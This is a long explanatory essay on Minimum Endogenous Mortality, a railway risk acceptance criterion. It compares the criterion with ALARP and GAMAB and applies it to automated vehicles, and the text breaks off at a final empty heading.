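# Minimum Endogenous Mortality as a risk acceptance criterion for AI

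## What the criterion says and how its limit is derived

Minimum Endogenous Mortality (MEM) is a rule from German railway safety for deciding whether a new technical system is safe enough to bring into use. The new system must not noticeably raise the lowest death rate from technological causes found in any age group. Engineers usually express this as the MEM limit, which allows one new system to add at most 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

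Minimum Endogenous Mortality is a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding when the remaining risk from a system such as a railway, pipeline or chemical plant is low enough. Nobody can remove all risk, and each further safeguard costs money, so engineers have to stop at some point. The criterion is fixed before anyone assesses the risk, because someone who already knows the result can usually find a limit that the result satisfies. *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, cites a Norwegian standard that requires this order.

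Some risk acceptance criteria are verbal, such as the demand that no single failure should lead to an accident. Others set a ceiling on the estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls these risk thresholds, and MEM is one of them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies tend to use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger specific safeguards. These serve as a proxy for risk but don't express how likely or how severe the harm would be. A system's capabilities are irrelevant under MEM, because the only input is an estimate of how many people the system will kill.

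### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person dies from a given system in a year. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once, usually given as a frequency for each number of deaths. The MEM limit applies to individual risk only.

Both definitions leave out many kinds of harm. AfR's *Verfahren zur Ermittlung der Sicherheit von Rohrfernleitungen* (2012), a report by the German government's advisory committee on pipelines, uses a wider definition that includes damage to property, infrastructure and ecosystems. The committee explains that most assessments still use deaths because the other losses are very hard to quantify and death is the worst thing that can happen to an individual.

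A worked example by Anders (2008), in *Ein Beitrag zur ganzheitlichen Sicherheitsbetrachtung des Bahnsystems*, a Dresden dissertation on rail safety, helps show how much individual and collective risk can differ. Rocks fall onto a stretch of track once every ten years. A weekend commuter passes the spot 100 times a year, spends four seconds in the danger zone each time, and dies if the rocks hit. The commuter is in the zone for 400 of the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year, so the individual risk is about 1.2 in a million per year. The train carries 650 passengers, so Anders adds up 650 such risks and gets a collective risk of 0.00078 deaths per year.

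The rockfall risk is about an eighth of the MEM limit, so it passes easily (this is a calculation, not a comparison that Anders makes). But the passengers all sit in the same train. If the same 650 people always travel together and the rocks kill all of them, the example describes a 650-death accident with a frequency of 1.2 in a million per year. Berg (2008), in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, reports a Dutch limit on societal risk under which an accident with 100 deaths must be rarer than 1 in ten million per year. The rockfall would exceed even the limit for 100 deaths by a factor of twelve. The Dutch wrote their limit for industrial plants, not railway lines, so the comparison doesn't show that the railway is unacceptable. It does show that a system can satisfy MEM comfortably and still fail a test for large accidents.

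### From a death rate to a limit

The criterion's name describes how its limit is derived. Haugen and Rausand use "endogenous mortality", R, for deaths due to "technological facts", which cover work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself activities, entertainment and sport. It does not refer to deaths from disease, as the word "endogenous" might suggest. "Minimum" refers to the age group in which R is lowest. In developed countries, this is the group aged 5 to 15, and its value of R is the baseline rate, Rm.

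The numbers then run as follows:

- Baseline rate: Rm = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 20 deaths per 100,000 people per year.
- Largest permitted addition: 10⁻⁵, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year.
- Ratio of the two: 20, so that one new system may raise the baseline by 5%, from 20 to 21.

Each part of the definition affects the resulting limit. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post for engineers of safety-critical software, paraphrases MEM as a minimal increase over existing overall death rates. This paraphrase omits both the age group and the restriction to technological causes. Without them, in a country where 1% of people die each year, 5% of the death rate would be 50 deaths per 100,000 people per year, fifty times the MEM limit.

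The limit applies per calendar year, regardless of how many hours a person uses the system. For someone in contact with a system around the clock, 1 in 100,000 per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, it is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, some eighteen times as much. The limit therefore allows a rarely used system to be far more dangerous during use. It also applies per person and does not cap total deaths. A system that reached everyone in a country of 80 million could kill 800 people a year and still meet the limit.

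### Why the safest age group?

Using children's death rate makes the limit strict, because the limit is 5% of the rate and theirs is the lowest of any age group. A better argument for using children, which Haugen and Rausand do not make, is that those between 5 and 15 choose few of the vehicles and machines around them. Adults bring many technological risks on themselves, for instance by riding motorcycles, and Anders reports that people take on individual risks up to a thousand times higher when the decision is their own. Children's death rate is therefore closer to the risk that technology imposes on people, which seems the right comparison for a new railway whose passengers and neighbours had no part in its design.

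The premise fits less well where no child comes near the system. A machine in a steelworks endangers adults who work there for pay, and MEM still measures it against the deaths of schoolchildren. One can defend this as deliberate caution, and there is a precedent of sorts. In the Dutch calculation of individual risk from hazardous plants, as Berg describes it, the analyst assumes a child who is one year old at the time of the accident and stays at the same spot for another seventy years. (There the child determines the exposure, whereas under MEM children determine the tolerance.)

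A deeper worry is that people may not accept the present rate of child deaths from technology, which MEM uses as its baseline. Haugen and Rausand distinguish several attitudes to reducing risk, and MEM combines two of them: holding the risk to every member of society below a given level, and treating risks that people have already accepted as acceptable in future. Preiss (2017), in *Methoden der Risikoanalyse in der Technik*, an Austrian handbook, separates acceptable risk, which needs no further reduction by society's general standards, from tolerable risk, which those affected put up with for the sake of the benefits. The risk of children dying in traffic is surely tolerable rather than acceptable in this sense. People put up with it while trying to reduce it, which is a weak basis for allowing more risk.

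### Why twenty?

Haugen and Rausand give the baseline mortality rate and the limit without explaining how the limit is derived from the baseline. The ratio between them is usually taken to mean that about twenty technical systems act on any one person, so each may add at most a twentieth of the baseline rate.

Suppose that is right and each of the twenty systems takes its full 1 in 100,000. Together they equal the baseline, and the rule then allows a new system to be as deadly as the average old one. This is harmless if the new system replaces an old one. If it is added to the existing ones, the total rises, and twenty such additions double it, although none of them is noticeable by the rule's standard. Nobody tracks the total. The Dutch limits on individual risk have the same gap, since according to Berg they apply to one establishment at a time and leave out the cumulative risk from several.

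The limit also depends on how many systems each person is assumed to be exposed to. With ten systems per person, the same reasoning would give a limit of 2 in 100,000, and with fifty it would give 0.4 in 100,000. The derivation also doesn't define where one system ends and the next begins. Signals, trains and level crossings could count as one system or as three, and three systems would get three allowances. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the European standard better known as EN 50126-2, partly addresses this with methods for dividing a safety target among the parts of a system. But someone must first decide what the whole system includes, which is much harder for technologies less self-contained than a railway.

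### What does "noticeably" mean?

MEM sets the threshold for a "significant" increase at 5%. Berg describes nuclear regulators' safety goals, under which a plant should not significantly increase the public's risk of death, and the permitted increase is less than about 0.1% of existing risks. As a share, that is fifty times stricter. The shares do not translate directly into limits, because the nuclear goals do not use the technological deaths of children as their base, but it is hard to see how the word "significantly" could support both figures.

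The 5% is a judgement about what people should have to bear. If the limit depended instead on whether anybody could notice the extra deaths in the statistics, a system could be acceptable in a small country and unacceptable in a large one, even with the same risk to each child. That cannot be what anyone intends. Among a million children, for example, the baseline means 200 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance typically moves that count up or down by about 14 (the square root of 200), which would hide the 10 extra deaths that MEM allows. Among ten million children, the baseline means 2,000 deaths, chance moves the count by about 45, and the 100 extra deaths would probably show.

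MEM's limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is a judgement that others share. In Berg's comparison of rules for people living near hazardous facilities, the usual European upper limit for existing installations is the same. Britain set the limit of tolerable risk at 1 in 10,000 but also required operators to reduce risks below that level as far as was reasonably practicable. But the Czech and Dutch limits for new installations were 1 in a million. MEM is a rule for new systems, so by that comparison it is ten times too lax. It looks strict compared with limits for workers. An example in Haugen and Rausand sets the highest acceptable individual risk for personnel at 1 in 1,000 per year and treats 1 in 100,000 as negligible.

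### Does the old baseline still hold?

Haugen and Rausand give the baseline of 2 in 10,000 for "developed countries" without specifying the year or the countries. At that rate, in a town with 10,000 children aged 5 to 15, two would die each year from technological causes, and a child's chance of dying that way between the fifth and fifteenth birthdays would be about 1 in 500. That is almost certainly too high for western Europe today.

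How much too high it is depends on which deaths are counted. Official statistics group accidents, suicides and homicides together as "external causes", a category that includes more than deaths caused by technology. For example, it includes a child who drowns in a lake, even if no machine was involved. Whoever updates Rm first has to decide which of these deaths to include, and that choice could change the result considerably.

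The effect on the limit is easier to calculate. Only the first row of the table comes from the railway literature. The lower baselines are illustrative, and the remaining figures are calculated.

| Baseline rate (deaths per 100,000 per year) | Limit if the permitted share stays at 5% | Share if the limit stays at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 50% |

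With a true baseline of 2 per 100,000, a single new system at the old limit would noticeably increase the death rate of the safest age group, raising it by half.

The rule defines the permitted risk by comparison with an existing one, which suggests that the limit should fall along with the baseline. Regulators elsewhere have also expected new technology to be safer than existing technology. Berg reports a general expectation that new nuclear plants should carry about a tenth of the risk of existing ones.

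One objection is that a country that had made itself safer would have to reject new systems it would once have admitted, including some that could replace something worse. Another is that smaller limits are harder to check, because the uncertainty of a risk analysis grows as the probabilities shrink. This uncertainty also affects the ethical case for a limit. *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Aven, 2007) examines the principle that people should not face a risk above certain limits, whatever it costs to prevent, and finds that it depends on some critical assumptions, including that analysts can measure risk accurately.

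A moving limit could also loosen if more children died, and each system admitted at the limit would raise the next baseline. If each system added 5% and the baseline were reset every time, the death rate would double after about fourteen systems, instead of twenty with a fixed baseline. A limit that could only fall would avoid this, but it would not help the country that had made itself safer.

Keeping the old figure regardless is defensible, and Berg's European comparison gives it some support. But it turns MEM into a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 that no longer depends on the mortality of schoolchildren.

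### From German safety science to a European standard

MEM may have originated with Albert Kuhlmann, a German engineer who wrote on safety science in the 1980s, but this is unconfirmed. Anders surveys the literature on how to set a limit for risk, citing work from 1981 onwards, and finds two tendencies. Some writers set a uniform limit on the risk itself, as MEM does, while others limit how much a given reduction in risk may cost.

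Anders also has an objection that applies to MEM, although he does not mention MEM by name. How much harm a dangerous failure causes depends on chance and on circumstances outside the system. Engineers can calculate only the probability or frequency of the failure from the design, so in his view only that is suitable as a binding limit. MEM sets a limit on deaths, so engineers must work back from it to a tolerable rate of dangerous failures. Every assumption they make, such as how many people are on the level crossing and how many of them survive, affects how strict the resulting limit is.

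A numerical criterion is in some ways unusual for Germany. German pipeline regulation, as AfR describes it, relies on detailed technical rules, while Britain and Switzerland calculate risks and compare them with an acceptance level. AfR doubts such levels because setting one requires a social convention, and the level is difficult to explain to people who bear more than the average risk. These doubts would also apply to MEM.

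The first edition of the European railway standard EN 50126, from 1999, introduced a systematic process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. It left the railways to decide how much risk to accept. Anders, writing while that edition was in force, describes its risk matrix as an abstract grid in which operators must decide for themselves what "rare" or "critical" means and where to set the limit. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, approved the current second part of the standard in July 2017. Section A.4 of its Annex A is devoted to MEM. DIN published the German edition in October 2018.

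Annex A is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and contains no requirements. It presents MEM as one of three methods for defining risk acceptance criteria, alongside ALARP (reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable) and GAME (be at least equivalent to an existing system). A railway may not need any of the three, since the main text also allows it to justify a risk by following a code of practice or by comparison with a reference system. MEM is useful when engineers estimate the risk explicitly and need a figure to compare the estimate with.

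CENELEC requires whoever selects a method to meet that method's mandatory requirements. But the scope of EN 50126-2 expressly excludes safety targets and quantities for specific railway applications, as does the first part of the standard, in the edition from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2018). A manufacturer can therefore use MEM and conform to EN 50126, but cannot cite the standard as requiring a limit of 1 in 100,000.

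## How it differs from ALARP and GAMAB

MEM compares the risk from a new system with a death rate in the population. The annex to EN 50126-2 also includes GAMAB, which compares the new system with an existing one, and ALARP, which compares the cost of making the system safer with the harm this would prevent. The same railway can therefore meet one criterion and fail another.

### ALARP

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British safety law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, built it into a framework after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, had recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power is tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides an individual's yearly risk of death into three zones:

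- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million. People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million. HSE does not usually ask for more, though operators must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

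The MEM limit of 1 in 100,000 falls in the middle of ALARP's tolerable zone for the public, which runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. An operator who just meets the MEM limit would still have to show a British regulator that no further reduction was reasonable. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a paper for the oil, gas and chemical industries, calls it a common misconception that a risk is ALARP simply because it falls in the tolerable zone.

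HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". According to Lewis, it chose 1 in 1,000 because that was roughly the risk in the most dangerous trades, such as mining and deep-sea fishing. British construction workers faced a much lower risk, about 1 in 21,000, in 1999/2000.

The deciding test under ALARP is usually gross disproportion, which comes from the 1949 court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a measure only after showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure is therefore compulsory even if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the reduction in risk.

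In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, a reduction equal to the MEM limit. Suppose a system exposes a million people to exactly the MEM limit and kills ten of them a year. Preventing all ten deaths would be worth £10 million a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, mentions a suggested upper factor of 10 for gross disproportion. With that factor, the operator might have to spend up to £100 million a year under ALARP, but nothing under MEM.

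### GAMAB

GAMAB is short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The principle is also called GAME, because French law now uses the words *globalement au moins équivalent* ("at least equivalent"). The railway standards have also shifted to this name. A guide to the earlier edition, *PD CLC/TR 50126-2:2007* (2007), has a section on "the GAMAB (GAME) principle", whereas the annex to CENELEC's 2017 standard lists only GAME.

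The word "globally" lets a designer make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a gain in another, or with stricter maintenance. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, bars operators from offsetting a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. MEM has no such safeguard, because it adds all deaths into one individual risk. HSE's framework sets a separate limit for large accidents at major industrial sites, where the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people must not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year.

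### Two invented cases

The figures in the first two rows are invented, and all risks are individual risks of death per year for members of the public.

| | New metro line | Replacement for an old system |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 2 in a million | 5 in 100,000 |
| New system | 6 in a million, or 3 in a million after a cheap fix | 3 in 100,000 |
| MEM | Acceptable without the fix | Not acceptable |
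| GAMAB | Not acceptable, even after the fix | Acceptable |
| ALARP | Acceptable only with the fix | Acceptable only if no reasonable measure is left |

The metro line passes MEM easily, since the limit is 10 in a million. It fails GAMAB because even the improved line is 50% more dangerous than the existing one. Under ALARP the line is in the tolerable zone, so the operator must make the fix unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If 200,000 people use the line, the fix prevents 0.6 deaths a year, worth £600,000 a year at HSE's 2001 value. A British inspector might also ask why the new line cannot match the old one's 2 in a million, since HSE treats existing good practice as the baseline and wants standards at least maintained where possible. In practice, ALARP may be closer to GAMAB than it appears in the table.

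The replacement system is the more awkward case for MEM. Its risk is three times the limit, but keeping the old system would result in two more deaths per 100,000 people each year. MEM rejects the replacement only if the limit is a fixed allowance for each system. MEM's verbal rule requires only that a new system not noticeably raise the death rate, and this one would lower it, so one could apply the limit to the net change and accept the replacement. That reading would save lives, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the limit, in which each of about twenty systems gets its own share of the baseline. Haugen and Rausand give the verbal rule and the numerical limit without distinguishing additions from replacements.

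### What each rule does badly

MEM sets the same limit on risk whatever the benefits. HSE points out that electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year and saves many more, for example by powering lifts and life-support machines. If it killed 2 in 100,000 and saved ten times as many, it would still exceed the MEM limit. The argument for a ceiling is that it protects people who bear a risk from which others benefit. HSE similarly objects to relying on costs and benefits alone, because that would put no upper limit on the risk to any one person.

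MEM also gives an operator no reason to improve a system that is already below the limit. PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, makes this complaint about risk acceptance criteria in general, and it seems right about MEM. Every rule lets operators stop reducing risk at some point, and HSE largely does so at 1 in a million, but MEM lets them stop at ten times that risk without even looking for a cheap improvement. PSA adds that a weak criterion is the right choice from a business perspective. This point has less force against MEM, because the company that has to meet the limit does not set it.

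GAMAB needs a predecessor for comparison, which a new kind of system may lack. For automated road transport, French law allows a specific safety study to establish the level of safety where no comparable system exists, as STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) explains. The study still needs a target, and STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) suggests deriving one from accident data on vehicles with human drivers, with safety margins added. The new system is then compared with human drivers instead of a previous system, which is close to a positive risk balance, the demand that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving.

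GAMAB can also allow a new system to be as unsafe as a poor predecessor. To prevent this, STRMTG requires the reference system to have run for at least two years with a good safety record, and the new design to take account of advances in good practice since then. A French regulator might well refuse to accept the old system in the second case, at 5 in 100,000, as a reference. This safeguard is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether the old system is safe enough, which GAMAB was supposed to make unnecessary.

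GAMAB has a less obvious drawback when the predecessor is very safe. Road accidents killed about 60 in every million people in Britain in 1999, so passengers who would otherwise drive might be much safer on a new metro line, even one that GAMAB rejects for being less safe than its predecessor. STRMTG forbids operators to count this gain, because doing so would lower the safety of future public transport. Similarly, HSE does not require a railway operator to consider whether higher fares will push people into cars, although the government may do so.

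ALARP requires a monetary value for preventing a death, and the values used vary considerably. Haugen and Rausand report about 25 million Norwegian kroner per prevented death for transport in Norway and up to 500 million in extreme cases offshore. Lewis gives a typical figure of £6 million for the British offshore industry, several times HSE's general value. HSE defends its figure as a measure of what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of anybody's life. It is hard to see how a regulator could avoid putting some value on safety. Even MEM in effect puts an unlimited value on preventing deaths above its limit and no value on preventing those below it.

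The larger problem with ALARP is how much it leaves to judgement. The withdrawn HSE guidance admits that it is unclear how the gross disproportion factor should rise with the risk. PSA finds ALARP difficult to make work as intended unless the regulator also regulates the process behind it. Lewis warns that risk calculations and cost-benefit analyses are inexact, because analysts omit hazards, make mistakes and work with uncertain data. Many decisions need no such calculations, however, because operators can follow established good practice. Lewis describes ALARP as a process in which engineers list every possible measure and carry out each one unless they can show that it is not reasonably practicable. Still, two competent assessors with the same risk estimate could disagree about whether ALARP requires a given measure, whereas under MEM they would agree on whether the risk is acceptable.

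### Can they be combined?

A regulator could use MEM as a ceiling and require ALARP beneath it. HSE's framework already works this way, with a fixed upper limit and a comparison of costs and gains below it. Replacing HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 with the MEM limit would make the ceiling for the public ten times stricter. The combination works well for the metro line, which meets the MEM limit but would still have to have the fix. It doesn't help the replacement system, which the ceiling rules out before anyone considers costs or the old system's record. A regulator would need an exception for replacements that reduce the total risk, much as HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable zone to continue for exceptional reasons.

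GAMAB can also be added as a third condition. Haugen and Rausand give an example for personnel that combines a maximum individual risk with ALARP and also requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. But as more conditions are added, the strictest one decides the outcome more often. The metro line, for example, would fail again if GAMAB were included.

### What European railway law uses

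Regulation 402/2013 sets out the European Union's common safety method for assessing risk on the railways. As under EN 50126-2, the company proposing a change can rely on a code of practice, a reference system or an explicit estimate of the risk. If a code of practice or a reference system covers a hazard, the company does not have to estimate the risk from that hazard.

For explicit estimates, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added harmonised design targets. Industry had wanted something similar for years. Braband (2007), in *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways*, put forward a common criterion that the European railway industry's association had already agreed. The Commission's targets limit how often a function of a technical system may fail:

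- **10⁻⁹ per operating hour** if the failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several.
- **10⁻⁷ per operating hour** if it could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one.

A company that meets the target does not have to reduce the risk further, as long as it also controls systematic faults, such as errors in the specification or design, and records the conditions for using the system safely. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) includes examples such as the emergency brake control of a locomotive and the authorisation to open train doors.

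The stricter target is close to the hourly MEM limit for someone exposed around the clock, but MEM limits deaths per person, while the design target limits failures per function. A function that runs continuously and just meets the stricter target fails about once in 114,000 years. A railway with a thousand such functions would have a potentially catastrophic failure about once in 114 years, however many people it carried. Anders preferred this kind of limit to a limit on deaths.

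The European Commission restricts the targets to electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems, and no member state may use them as overall targets for its railway. They are the strictest targets that one country can normally demand before it recognises a system developed in another. A country can demand stricter ones only through a notified national rule, and only to maintain its existing level of safety. A German authority could not use MEM alone to impose a stricter target on an electronic signalling system from France.

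The regulation contains no reference to MEM. MEM can still be used only for explicit estimation where the design targets do not apply, such as for mechanical hazards, operational risks and the risk from a railway as a whole. It suits whole-railway risk best, because it limits the total risk that a system adds to a person's life. But even there, French regulators would not accept a MEM calculation by itself. STRMTG considers a purely quantitative demonstration unsuitable for a complete transport system because too many complex factors affect its safety.

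## Applying the limit to automated vehicles and other products that contain AI

Most texts that apply MEM to products containing AI are about road vehicles. Automotive engineers adopted the rule unchanged from the railways, and there are now newer alternatives written for cars.

### How MEM reached the car industry

In a 2018 blog post on risk analysis, Philip Koopman, a specialist in embedded software at Carnegie Mellon University, advised designers of safety-critical systems to try existing criteria before making up their own. He listed MEM, ALARP, GAMAB and two German rules. The first German rule, *Mindestens Gleiche Sicherheit*, requires anyone who departs from accepted practice to show at least the same level of safety. The second, "not more than unavoidable", calls for reasonable safety measures at reasonable cost.

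A year later, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, applied MEM to automated cars on motorways. They replaced the railway standard's mortality data, which date from the 1980s, with recent figures and got a limit of about 0.25 deaths per 100,000 people per year, a quarter of the usual MEM limit. This limit is one-twentieth of their baseline mortality of 5 per 100,000. That baseline is only a quarter of the 20 per 100,000 given in the railway literature for technology alone, even though it comes from general mortality tables. Those tables include deaths from disease, so a baseline restricted to technological causes would be lower still.

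The automotive standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, also names MEM. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera and its software fail to recognise a pedestrian. Such errors are a particular concern with AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that components developers don't usually class as safety-relevant can introduce such hazards once they contain AI.

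*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 lists MEM, ALARP, GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible grounds for an acceptance criterion, and permits others. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard for promoting these quantitative criteria without requiring anyone to quantify risk. A manufacturer can therefore comply with ISO 21448 without using MEM or any other numerical limit.

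### From a yearly limit to an hourly target

The MEM limit is a yearly risk per person, but engineers usually measure a vehicle's safety per hour or per kilometre. To convert the limit, they have to assume how much a person uses the vehicle each year. For someone who rides for 400 hours a year, a little over an hour a day, the limit of 1 in 100,000 per year becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours.

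The European Commission (2022) leaves manufacturers to define their acceptance criteria in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers EU approval of fully automated vehicles. A footnote suggests an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or 10 deaths per 100 million hours, for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport services. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregated data on current EU road accidents.

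The table compares these figures for someone who travels 400 hours a year. All the conversions assume that each vehicle carries one person, who bears the whole risk.

| Basis | Deaths per 100 million hours | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicative figure | 10 | 4 |
| German road deaths today | About 8 | About 3.3 |
| MEM limit | 2.5 | 1 |
| MEM limit as updated by Junietz and colleagues | About 0.6 | 0.25 |

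The EU figure is four times the MEM limit and close to the present risk on German roads, as expected for a figure based on accident data. But it counts all deaths per vehicle, including those of pedestrians, whereas MEM limits the risk to each person. In an automated bus with 20 passengers, the 10⁻⁷ per hour would be shared among them, so each passenger's risk would be 0.2 per 100,000 per year, a fifth of the MEM limit. A car and a bus could therefore both meet the EU figure while only the bus satisfied MEM.

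### Can anyone show that a vehicle meets the target?

ISO 21448 gives a formula for how much test driving is needed to demonstrate a target rate. If dangerous events happen independently and at a constant rate, the required driving time without an event is −ln(1 − α) divided by the tolerable rate, where α is the desired level of confidence. For 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of at most 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours would therefore take about 120 million hours without a death. A thousand test cars running day and night would need almost 14 years to accumulate those hours.

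The standard's example shortens the test by counting hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, instead of deaths. Engineers estimate the chances that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody averts the accident, and that the accident is severe enough to kill. If these chances multiply to 1 in 100, the car may show the behaviour up to 2.5 times per million hours, and the test shrinks to 1.2 million hours.

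Putze and colleagues find several faults in this method. It ignores that a car can fail in more than one way. If ten kinds of behaviour were equally dangerous, each would be allowed only a tenth of the limit, and the test would grow to 12 million hours. The method also treats the three chances as known from field data, although an automated car's own decisions, such as its route, affect which situations it meets.

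Betschinske and colleagues examined many proposals for reducing test driving, including simulation, and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove before launch that a vehicle meets any of the proposed risk levels, and they recommend monitoring vehicles in service. This weakens MEM as a condition for approval, because the regulator would rely on an estimate for the first few years.

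### A fleet that saves lives and still fails

About 2,800 people die on German roads each year, in a population of about 84 million. That is 3.3 deaths per 100,000 people, more than three times the MEM limit, so human driving would fail the criterion if it were a new technology.

If automated cars replaced every human driver in Germany and halved road deaths, they would save 1,400 lives a year but still kill 1.7 people per 100,000. If MEM applies to the deaths that the new system causes, this fleet would fail the criterion, as would any other that cut deaths by less than about 70%.

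It would be acceptable under the criterion of positive risk balance. The German transport ministry's ethics commission, which Junietz and colleagues quote, made a "positive balance of risks" a condition for licensing automated driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, use human driving as their baseline.

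MEM also gives odd results while the fleet is growing. If automated cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill 0.33 people per 100,000 residents when they did 10% of the driving, which is well within the limit. They would exceed the limit at about 30% of the driving, although no car had become less safe. (These figures average the risk over all residents; someone who rode only in these cars would be over the limit from the start.) MEM can therefore be too lenient with a small fleet that prevents no deaths and too strict with a large one that prevents many.

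Comparison with human drivers also needs less data if the events compared are common enough. Suppose a company's driverless taxis cover 200 million miles and are involved in 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Injury crashes are common enough that chance is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the result would be strong evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries on those roads.

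It would be much weaker evidence about deaths. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the taxis would have driven for 10 million hours. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.8 deaths in that time at the German rate in the table. Even if nobody died, 10 million hours is only a twelfth of the driving time needed to show that the taxis meet the MEM limit. Deaths might not fall as much as injury crashes. If they did fall by the same 80% in Germany, the rate would be about 0.7 per 100,000, which would satisfy the usual MEM limit but not the updated one.

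One difficulty with positive risk balance is deciding which human drivers to use as the benchmark. Accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and the JRC acknowledges that the EU figure does not reflect the performance of competent and careful drivers. Manufacturers are supposed to consider that performance where data exist. Another difficulty is deciding how soon a new system must be safer. Junietz and colleagues point out that each new generation of airliners at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing fleet, then became the safest after five to ten years. Strictly requiring improvement from the first day might have kept those aircraft out of service.

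### Deaths added or the net change?

If the limit applied to the net change in risk, the fleet that halves road deaths would pass MEM, as would the replacement for an old system in the comparison with GAMAB and ALARP. This is the more sensible reading for automated cars, because they mostly replace journeys that people would otherwise make with a human driver. An exception is a commuter who gives up the train for an automated car, whose net risk may well increase.

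However, a net figure for the whole population can hide an increased risk to some people. Suppose the fleet halves deaths overall, but the risk to cyclists rises from 2 to 4 per 100,000 because the software recognises bicycles poorly. The fleet would satisfy positive risk balance applied to the total, but it would fail MEM if the regulator calculated the net change separately for each group, because the cyclists' risk rises by twice the limit.

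Calculated this way, MEM would limit the added risk to each group, which positive risk balance does not do, and it would no longer block a fleet that makes everyone safer. Group figures would also suit a limit on individual risk better than a national total does. However, regulators would need reliable accident data for each group and an estimate of the risk its members would have faced without automated cars. They would also have to decide which groups to examine, because one can always find a small enough group whose risk has gone up.

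### The objection from fleet size

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, makes the opposite criticism of MEM in *What is an acceptable risk?*, an article previewing a talk at the 2025 Safetronic conference. The article argues that MEM, GAMAB, ALARP and positive risk balance all permit more accidents than mature safety-critical systems in cars cause. These criteria refer to a rate of critical events, such as 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. One death per billion hours looks tiny to a single driver, but a manufacturer sells the same system to many drivers.

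The article's example is a driver assistance system in more than 100,000 vehicles, each of which uses it for more than 1,000 hours over its lifetime. With exactly 100,000 vehicles and 1,000 hours each, the fleet would use the system for 100 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1, and the chance of at least one death would be about 10%.

At the MEM limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same fleet could be expected to cause 2.5 deaths, with about a 92% chance of at least one. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy MEM and still be very likely to face a fatal accident caused by its product.

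That is a serious problem for the manufacturer, which may have to recall the system and defend itself in court. It is less clearly a problem for the public. At the German rate in the table, ordinary driving would kill about eight people over 100 million hours. An assistance system that prevented three of those deaths and caused 0.1 would be well worth having. Even if it caused 2.5, slightly fewer people would die than without it.

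### Effectively no fleet incidents

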